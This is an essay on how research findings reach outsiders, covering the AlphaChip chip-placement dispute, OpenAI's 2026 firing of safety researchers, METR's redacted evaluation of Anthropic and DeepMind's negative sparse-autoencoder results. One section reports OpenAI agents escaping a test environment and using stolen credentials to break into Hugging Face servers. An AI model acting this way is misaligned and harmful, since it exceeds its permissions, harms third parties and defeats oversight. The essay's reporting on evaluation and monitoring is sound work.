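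### Google's refusal

Google says that an independent internal committee reviewed the paper and declined to publish it. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn statement from the lawsuit that the draft's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee doubted the rebuttal's much poorer results for the AI system because another Google team had reproduced the system's results on the original data. The *Nature* authors also gave the committee short scripts with which the AI system beat the rebuttal's version of annealing. They say they still do not know where the rebuttal's numbers came from.

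This objection is more serious than Google's complaint that "Stochastic Parrots" was missing references. If the authors ran the AI system badly, their comparison is poor evidence of how well it works. But the scripts came from the people they were criticizing, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the rebuttal used an internal version of Google's software. The lawsuit also alleges that the committee's chairs reported to Jeff Dean, who co-wrote the *Nature* article.

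Emily Bender had published her paper without Google's approval, but the outside coauthors could not do the same with this one. They had the text and could have rerun RePlAce, but the AI system's results came from inside Google. Publishing those results without permission would have exposed their Google colleagues, and probably themselves, to legal action.

Chatterjee said he would take his concerns to Google's chief executive and board, and the company fired him in March 2022. It declined to tell Reuters why. Goldie told the New York Times that Chatterjee had harassed her and Mirhoseini for years by spreading misinformation about them. His lawyer denied this. Google had given Chatterjee a written warning in April 2021 for, among other things, making "uncredible claims" of fraud. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator who said Chatterjee had admitted to having no evidence of fraud.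 Chatterjee denies admitting this and says he had extensive evidence.

The technical question does not depend on whether anyone committed fraud. Eli Collins, a Google vice president who defended Chatterjee in an internal discussion, wrote that he saw no cheating, but rather researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them.

### An unsigned draft

The draft appeared online on 28 March 2022. Two Google employees confirmed to Reuters that it was authentic (*Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*, Inquirer, 2022). Without that confirmation, readers would have had little reason to trust an unsigned scan. Chatterjee says he did not leak it and does not know who did. He calls it an older draft, so the committee may have judged a different version from the one posted.

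Patrick Madden, a chip design researcher at Binghamton University, told Reuters that he had never seen a paper without a good comparison point. He wanted results on standard benchmarks, which are public test designs that anyone can use to try any method. At least one peer reviewer of the *Nature* paper had asked for the same thing, according to the reviewers' notes. Google answered that a comparison with humans was more relevant and that software licences had prevented it from mentioning other tests.

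Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, described the work as "independently replicated". Goldie and colleagues later explained that another Google team had done the replication. A second team can catch mistakes in the code, but scientists usually call a replication independent only if the people doing it have no stake in the result. One Google researcher complained that the leak had unfairly raised doubts about everything the company publishes.

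### The San Diego replication

Google had released part of its code in January 2022, so outsiders could try the method. Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, two professors in San Diego, set out to do so with their students. Both had helped create RePlAce, which gave them a stake in the outcome. But Kahng had also been one of *Nature*'s peer reviewers, and had written a favourable commentary that welcomed the authors' plan to release their code.

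Two essential parts of the released software were compiled programs that outsiders could not read. One calculated the cost function and the other positioned the clusters of gates. The team reverse-engineered both and wrote its own simulated annealing program from the description in the leaked draft. Madden told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Updates Spark Uproar*, that the group worked for about a year, in contact with Google, and called the result "a sincere best effort."

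In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) compared layout methods on three open processor designs: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool Group. A commercial program then routed the wires, so the team could measure real wire length, power and timing as well as estimated layout quality. They reported that human experts' layouts beat those from Google's method on the two larger designs. Markov used the team's figures to compare running times. Google's method took 32.31 hours, annealing took 12.5 hours, and a tool from the software company Cadence took three minutes.

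Madden used the team's results to compare wire length across 18 chips. With RePlAce's average set at 1, Google's method averaged 1.35 and annealing 1.17. Google's own employees had reported about the same gap in the leaked draft, where RePlAce needed 26% less wire than the AI system, which means the AI system needed 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much. The outside team, however, had trained the network without the pre-training that Google considered essential.

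The team could not repeat the experiments in the *Nature* article. Google has not released the TPU designs behind the main results, or the 20 it used to pre-train the network. The team also said that the public code lacked pre-training scripts, so the team trained the network from scratch on each design. Google disputes this, saying that pre-training means only running the program on several examples and that the code always allowed it.

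### Google's reply

*That Chip Has Sailed* argued in November 2024 that the San Diego researchers had tested a much weaker version of the system. Goldie and colleagues compared testing it without pre-training to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. On Ariane, they wrote, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also objected to the computing power and length of training used in the San Diego tests, and to the age of the chip technology. Chips with features below 10 nanometres have different wiring problems, so a layout-scoring formula tuned for them may not suit older chips.

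They also pointed out that even this weakened version had beaten RePlAce in the San Diego team's own results, and that RePlAce had failed to produce any layout in two of six cases. They added that the team had not shared some of the processed design files needed to repeat its tests, despite more than ten requests. The complaint was fair, since the team had criticised Google for withholding data.

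The reply dealt with the leaked rebuttal in a few paragraphs, mostly by quoting the committee. Its reference list includes "Stronger Baselines" without authors, as a scan of a document with no publication date. Google's researchers knew who some of the authors were, but because the paper had been posted anonymously, they could cite it as if its authors were unknown.

The missing names also misled readers in the critics' favour. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, presented the leaked draft and the San Diego paper as two separate evaluations that both found against Google. He published a new version in a computing magazine in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Markov had not told readers that he coauthored the draft. Anyone who relied on his article would have thought he was assessing other people's work. They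 also wrote that he had not disclosed his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. The magazine's publisher has since added a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

### The updated replication

Instead of only arguing back, the San Diego team ran the tests again. A peer-reviewed journal accepted the new paper in December 2025. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, changed the experiments to answer Google's main objections:

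| Google's objection | First test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also used the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024 |
| Too little computing power | 8 GPUs and 26 processes collecting training data | 8 GPUs and 256 processes (Google had used 16 and 512) |
| Training ended too early | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeated attempts after failures |
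| Old chip technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7 nanometres added |

The team still used less computing power than Google had for the *Nature* article, but Google's own publications supported this choice. In a 2022 paper, Google researchers had recommended the eight-GPU arrangement and found that adding data-collecting processes sped up training without improving the result. Google also wrote in its January 2022 instructions for the public code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the article, so it seems reasonable that outsiders skipped pre-training.

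Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing program, which now runs 80 searches at once and pauses nine times to replace the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

Ariane in 7-nanometre technology is probably the fairest test for Google, because Google published that version itself. The team's training runs reached a lower cost than Google's reference result of 0.787, which suggests that the team was running the system properly.

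| Method | Cost (lower is better) | Estimated wire length (mm) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, from scratch | 0.772 | 958 | 37.9 |
| Google's system, pre-trained by Google | 0.761 | 939 | 55.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 804 | 11.1 |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 952 | 0.03 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.946 | 745 | 0.02 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 931 | Not reported |

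Annealing scored only slightly better on the estimate than Google's pre-trained network, but used 14% less wire. The Cadence tool scored worse on the estimate and used the least wire.

The team also tested each of the three processors in three technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing had the lowest estimated cost in six cases and Google's system in the other three, which were all versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. After routing, annealing used less wire than Google's pre-trained network in seven cases, though the network had better overall timing in more than half. The Cadence tool used the least wire in eight. Google's system also needed far more computing. For one version of BlackParrot, the pre-trained network used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and less than three for the Cadence tool.

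Pre-training did help on an enlarged Ariane with 532 blocks that the team made. Training from scratch failed on this design, while Google's pre-trained network succeeded after 189 hours. Annealing found a slightly better layout in ten hours. On the ordinary designs, pre-training did not produce the large speedup Google had described. Training was also unpredictable, and could succeed in one run and fail in the next on the same machine with the same settings.

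The team also tested how well the cost formula predicts the final result. They ranked 30 of the system's better layouts of Ariane by estimated cost and by their final measurements, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.05 for the worst timing error. Google had already answered a similar finding in the first paper by saying that AI training often uses rough targets, as when a language model is trained to guess the next word. But the weak agreement still makes it doubtful that spending six hours lowering this cost will produce a better chip.

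Google's remaining evidence is that its engineers use the system, which the company named AlphaChip in 2024. Goldie and colleagues report that it produced 10, 15 and 25 layouts for three successive generations of TPU, and seven for another Google processor. They argue that the company would not risk a multi-billion-dollar chip project to defend a research paper. This is good evidence that the layouts work, but outsiders can't tell from it whether annealing or a commercial tool would have done as well with the same effort.

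### *Nature*, the lawsuit and the work of 2026

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note to the article saying its editors were investigating concerns about the performance claims. It retracted Kahng's commentary the same month because new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment. The investigation ended in Google's favour in April 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor's message that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 *Nature* published an addendum with further details of the method and removed the note.

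The addendum did not include the designs that outsiders would need to repeat the main experiments. *Nature*'s decision is therefore evidence against the accusations of misconduct, but weaker evidence on whether the system outperforms good alternatives. *Nature* also decided before Google's reply to San Diego and the updated tests appeared.

In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss Chatterjee's claims of wrongful termination and whistleblower retaliation, according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). Such a ruling lets a case proceed but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. By late 2026 there was no public report of a verdict or settlement.

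As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had published a reproduction of the article's claims. Several people outside the team, including a peer reviewer, had repeated its annealing results. Later research has moved towards building better systems. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) write that reinforcement learning methods often fall short of expert layouts, and they mostly blame the reward. For example, AlphaChip's network gets no feedback until it has placed every block, so it is hard to tell which decisions were good. They propose learning the reward from layouts made with the help of human experts. They did not test AlphaChip itself.

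Stanford students Hagenlocker, Herrmann and Schreyögg wrote in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Chip Macro Placement* that they knew of no earlier published learning-based system that had beaten RePlAce on overall cost across a set of 17 public designs. Their system beat it on 16 of them, but it starts from RePlAce's layout and improves on it. This suggests that learning may be more useful for refining the layouts conventional programs produce than for replacing those programs.

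### The leak and the replication compared

The leaked draft contained a test that nobody outside Google could have run in 2022. The Google researchers had the internal software and could pre-train the network for 48 hours, whereas the San Diego researchers had no pre-trained network from Google until August 2024. Google later objected that the first replication lacked pre-training. The draft's test had already addressed this objection, though Google said it could not reproduce the result. The draft also gave the San Diego researchers a usable description of annealing. Chip designers learned from the draft that some of Google's own specialists doubted the *Nature* article, nine months after the article appeared, while other groups were deciding whether to build on it.

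The committee's main charge was that the draft's authors had run the AI system badly, and an unsigned paper without code could not answer that. The San Diego team faced much the same charge but could respond, because its members were named, its code was open, and it could repeat the experiments with Google's own network. Journal reviewers then examined the work in two rounds, and the whole process took until December 2025, more than four years after the *Nature* article.

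The replication also showed which of the draft's findings hold more widely. Annealing did well on most of the newer designs. RePlAce did not win as easily or as consistently as the leaked draft suggested. It needed less wire than any version of Google's system in six of the nine cases, by up to about 25%, but more in the other three.

The two studies are less independent than they look, because the San Diego team took its annealing method from the draft and its professors had helped create RePlAce. Even so, the open results are strong evidence against the claim that Google's system generally beats good conventional methods. They can't show how it performs on TPU designs, which only Google has. Google could still run its system on public designs, as Madden and others have asked since 2022. Communications of the ACM requested such results in 2024, but the company did not provide any.

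## Sharing findings with outside experts: OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The San Diego researchers could answer Google because they had public chip designs and code. Outsiders have no such material for assessing an unreleased AI model, because the model and the records of its behaviour stay inside the company. An employee who wants an independent opinion has to show or describe that evidence to someone outside. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. The three deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks they shared.

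### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI then let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI. The report, published in late August, gave new details about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, although its authors called the investigation "brief", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment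 to safety* (2026).

Two of the dismissed employees, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact, so talking to outsiders was part of the job. Balesni also worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to human monitoring. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development. More than a thousand AI company employees adopted the term in an open letter in July.

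### What OpenAI says they breached

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), concerned both access to information and its handling. The company said an internal investigation had confirmed that the employees went "outside established company procedures". It told CBS News that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not name the employees or any outside organisation. The allegation that the employees had shared information with a safety group came from the Journal's sources (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

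The company has added little since. On 9 October it called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that there had been a number of violations, but did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that OpenAI also objected to something in that work, but it has not identified any document, message or recipient.

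Some of this silence has innocent explanations. Employers seldom discuss individual dismissals, and OpenAI could not describe a leaked secret in detail without spreading it further. But because of the silence, outsiders cannot tell whether there was a serious leak or only a procedural violation.

### What the researchers say

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied being the source for an article in The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Each then posted an account of the dismissal on X.

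Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave a reason only orally, which was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Nobody said which communication this meant or when it took place. A security guard took Korbak's badge. Balesni recalled being told in an exit call that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak of intellectual property. Balesni wrote, "I never shared company IP," and called the firing pretextual.

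According to Wang, OpenAI objected to Wang accessing an executive's email. Wang says he or she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, no longer needed it, and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. By the employees' own accounts, then, only two of the three dismissals concern sharing findings with outside experts.

Balesni and OpenAI could both be right. According to the letter, quoted by ABC News, Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". That would support the claim that no intellectual property got out. It also means Balesni decided what counted as sensitive, and a company with an approval procedure may treat that decision as the breach, even if the material was harmless. It is not public whether OpenAI had such a procedure for this work, or whether it had left the judgement to Balesni.

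The main facts still in dispute are whether confidential material left the company without permission, who received it, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. OpenAI has published no findings from its investigation, and Korbak's and Balesni's accounts rest on their memory of conversations. They would risk breaching their confidentiality obligations by publishing the exchanges that might clear them. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment on the dismissals.

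Nobody has reported that OpenAI stopped the three researchers from publishing a paper. The only publication anyone has linked to the alleged sharing is The Information's article, and the researchers deny giving the outlet information. The case is therefore weak evidence of suppressed research, but it is better evidence of how uncertain an employee's position becomes when outsiders need the company's data.

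The dismissals also resemble an earlier case. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, and Aschenbrenner later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers, according to Riley.

### The warning of a chilling effect

Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that communications about the firings had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Wang warned more bluntly on X: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

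OpenAI rejected this and shared with NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping models open to monitoring and continuing to work with outside researchers. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the memo's author wrote. Sam Altman had promised on 12 September to expand evaluators' access, and the company says it still intends to.

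There is good evidence that OpenAI tolerates a lot of open disagreement. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who regularly disagree with company strategy on X. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. But these researchers were publishing opinions, while someone who deals with an outside evaluator handles internal evidence. Being well known on X gives that person little protection if the company decides they shared too much of it.

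Some employees have probably become more cautious, whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. The number is unknown, and the three had an interest in describing the damage as large. But staff who work with evaluators have learned that colleagues lost their jobs for crossing a line, and the public explanation doesn't make clear where that line is. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

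### Why this route differs from coauthorship

Emily Bender could defend "Stochastic Parrots" using published sources. METR also has expertise and independence, but it needs the logs, the unreleased model and the internal test results, which belong to the company.

Sharing findings with outside experts puts an employee at risk earlier than coauthoring a paper does. A coauthor's employer usually objects when a paper is about to appear, when both sides can see what the draft contains. When an employee shows internal evidence to an evaluator, the conversation itself can be a breach, even if the evaluator publishes nothing. Permission for one exchange also does not cover the next. An employee authorised to explain one incident may be asked about an older incident or a newer model, and has to decide on the spot whether to answer.

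A careful employee will then tell the evaluator less, and the evaluator may not notice what is missing. Outside experts are of limited use if the only people who know where to look are afraid to tell them.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Companies can avoid much of this danger by authorising the access themselves, but then they negotiate over what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised editorial independence in September, but as late as 5 October they still wanted strict control over publication, according to Stan's summary of a Reuters report. Reuters cited two people with knowledge of the talks, one of whom said Anthropic's discussions with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

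The companies worried most that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluation teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, because someone who has seen how one company trains its models cannot forget it when they move to another. But employees would probably speak less freely with company staff watching. An evaluator confined to one company could not compare its practices with a competitor's, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators to give each company its own.

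The contract terms are only partly public. Anthropic's right of approval applies to new firms, while OpenAI says it usually removes secret details from reports. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that apparently lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be remarkably generous and fits poorly with the rest of the article, which describes the contract in a single sentence, too little to support firm conclusions.

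METR's own publications show more clearly how terms can differ. In its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model, METR (2026) disclosed that it had written the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR had approved the final text. The summary appeared in Anthropic's documentation for the model. Two months later, METR published a larger assessment itself. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that report, and METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

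The later terms are better for readers, who know something was removed when a cut is disclosed but can't tell when a sentence has been edited. METR set out this approach to transparency on 14 October, the day after the Reuters report.

Anthropic explained its side a day later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It proposed instead to give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Under this arrangement, the public has to trust METR's judgement where METR's evidence isn't public.

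### METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026

METR's report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the best available test of this arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists their sources as about fifteen interviews with employees and internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

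The access grew during the project. In October Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

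| Estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The choice of method evidently matters a great deal, since a figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

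METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this judgement substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

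### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

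The reason is plausible because detailed evidence of what speeds up AI research could show others how to speed up theirs. That would hurt Anthropic's business and could also add to the danger METR was studying. Readers cannot check whether Anthropic cut only what this reason justified, but METR can because it saw the uncut evidence.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the loss greater, because readers lose the chance to examine the same evidence and disagree, as well as losing detail.

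Outside readers can still check some things. Epoch AI publishes its own version of the index, so anyone can estimate the trend for public models and see whether progress has sped up. METR's range of results shows how much the "about twice" figure depends on its choices. A table in the report separates the important evidence METR could discuss from the evidence it could not, and METR says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. The 80% figure is much harder to test from outside because it depends on how Anthropic's staff use AI.

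The assessment also produced a criticism that would have been hard to make without access to a private report. In the public version of that report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

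METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too, and it left in an unflattering comparison with its private report. That counts in favour of its claim that the cuts were meant to keep information from competitors, not to avoid embarrassment.

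### Authorised access and unauthorised sharing

Authorised access normally gives an evaluator far more evidence than a leak would. METR had eleven weeks, interviews and a private report to compare with the public one, while Aschenbrenner described sharing a single document. But an insider can choose the document that the company would least like an outsider to see, which an evaluator may not know exists. Authorised investigations can also lack depth, as the brief Hugging Face investigation shows.

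An authorised evaluator also has a recognised right to publish, even if the company can cut the evidence, whereas someone who receives material without the company's permission has no such right and may be sued for using it. An organisation that hopes to keep its access to the company has another reason to stay quiet. Unauthorised sharing may therefore inform a few specialists without making anything public.

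Insiders take less risk when the company has approved the exchange, as Anthropic had when METR interviewed its employees for an official assessment. But if Korbak's account is accurate, even the designated contact for an authorised investigation can lose their job over how they talked to the evaluator. California's new whistleblower law would be little help, since it does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. The contact's job would be safer if each investigation had a written scope stating what the contact may share and who decides in doubtful cases. A company that dismissed someone could also then point to the rule that the person had broken.

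## Negative results on the Alignment Forum: Google DeepMind's interpretability team

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a method it had spent much of its effort on did worse than a far simpler one. The case is included for contrast, because there is no evidence that Google refused to let the team publish. The researchers posted the work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong under their own names, and said they had not considered it "a good fit" for a paper. Any disadvantages compared with a paper therefore came from the forum or the researchers' own choices.

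The post *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, was the second of the Google DeepMind team's informal updates. In the first, the researchers asked readers to treat its contents like an idea a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and said they expected some of them to be wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

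A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that splits them into many separate features. It approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern that the SAE learned in training, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. An SAE may have more than 100,000 patterns, but training penalises both inaccurate sums and the use of many patterns at once, so nearly all the f values are zero. Researchers try to name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. In an example from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a conference paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, the sentence "the quick brown fox jumps over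 a lazy dog" might activate features for animals, colours and movement.

An SAE is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so it might reveal some that researchers had not thought of. But it is hard to check whether its features are right, because nobody has a list of the concepts the model really uses.

A linear probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and fit a weight w to each activation:

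score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c

A high score means that the prompt is probably harmful. Probes are cheap, but they can only find what the labels describe.

### The harmful-intent experiment

Since they could not check the features directly, Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of spotting prompts from users who want to cause harm, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the concepts that matter, while an ordinary probe uses every activation and can pick up accidental patterns.

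The team took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful requests. They turned other harmful requests into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. This gave them 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. The unfamiliar set had another 3,850 examples from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks. The activations came from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download.

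The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE feature did much worse and generally could not fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had predicted they would do better. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

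The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's approximations of the activations instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information the probes needed to generalise.

SAEs did help the team check its data. One of the features that best separated the two collections seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed several accidental differences like this. The linear probe might otherwise have learned these differences, so removing them helped it too, and the team acknowledged that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs.

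The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority. It said its experiment alone would not have justified this, but other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things. The team thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs and that they would not be a "game-changer", though it did not call them useless.

### Comments as review

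Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had built methods on SAEs, raised the most serious objection in an exchange on X that he copied into the forum comments. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe on this task. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. In his view, a negative answer would show a limit of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

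Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this experiment was only one factor in the decision, which also rested on several failed applications and known defects in SAEs. He argued that a large gap on a task people care about still counts against SAEs, whether the fault lies in the SAEs or in the idea that "harmful intent" is a single concept inside the model. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved. Arthur Conmy, another author, agreed with most of Marks's argument and had become more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole. Another coauthor compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups and is useful for a first look but often draws boundaries in the wrong places. Marks then accepted that people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts "probably do have a big update to make."

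Marks's objection is strong, and the authors had partly conceded it in the post, writing that they were no longer sure whether even an ideal SAE should win this test. The experiment is good evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful prompts, but weaker evidence about how well they capture what a model represents.

Other readers found smaller problems. One corrected a mislabelled chart, and another asked for a missing reference. A third criticised a separate part of the post, about changing how SAEs are trained, as unprincipled. The authors agreed that the change might be harmful and said they would have checked it further if they were continuing with SAEs. The critic then noticed that the post already discussed the problem. Another reader suggested a fairer test, predicting whether the model would refuse a request, but apparently no one replied. Two commenters mainly promoted their own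 projects.

This exchange was open, so readers could see who objected, on what grounds, and how the other side replied. In Google's internal review of "Stochastic Parrots", even the paper's authors could not see this. The forum commenters mostly discussed what the result meant, though, and none reported repeating the experiment. Outsiders could not have repeated it exactly, because part of the unfamiliar set came from an internal chat dataset.

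The post also has faults that a reviewer or editor would probably have caught. Two notes marked "TODO" remain where the authors meant to add links. In the summary, they call the SAE probes "distinctly worse" on unfamiliar prompts, but in the results section they say that only a small gap remains with five or more features. The post gives exact scores for the linear probe but not for most of the SAE probes, so readers have to judge the gap from charts.

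### The peer-reviewed study

Kantamneni and colleagues asked much the same question in a paper they released as a preprint in February 2025, a month before the DeepMind post. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it later that year. The paper is not an independent check on the post, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan coauthored both, and its two lead authors did the work in a research training programme under Nanda.

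The ICML study is much broader than the DeepMind work, which covered one task on one model. It used 113 datasets and repeated its main results on two more models. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Its authors tested four conditions in which ordinary probes might perform poorly: very little data, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. For each dataset, they chose the best conventional method using validation data and measured it on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the available methods and repeated the process. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage in any of the four conditions.

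Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, the paper's lead authors, describe in the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how early successes shrank or disappeared. When they let SAE probes combine information from a whole text, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once they gave conventional probes a similar ability. They had also thought that only SAEs could expose accidental patterns in a dataset, but a conventional probe found the same patterns in a simple check that Nanda suggested.

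They made these comparisons before the conference published the paper, so its rigour was not all due to peer reviewers. Much of it came from building a case that would satisfy sceptical specialists, which the DeepMind team had chosen not to do.

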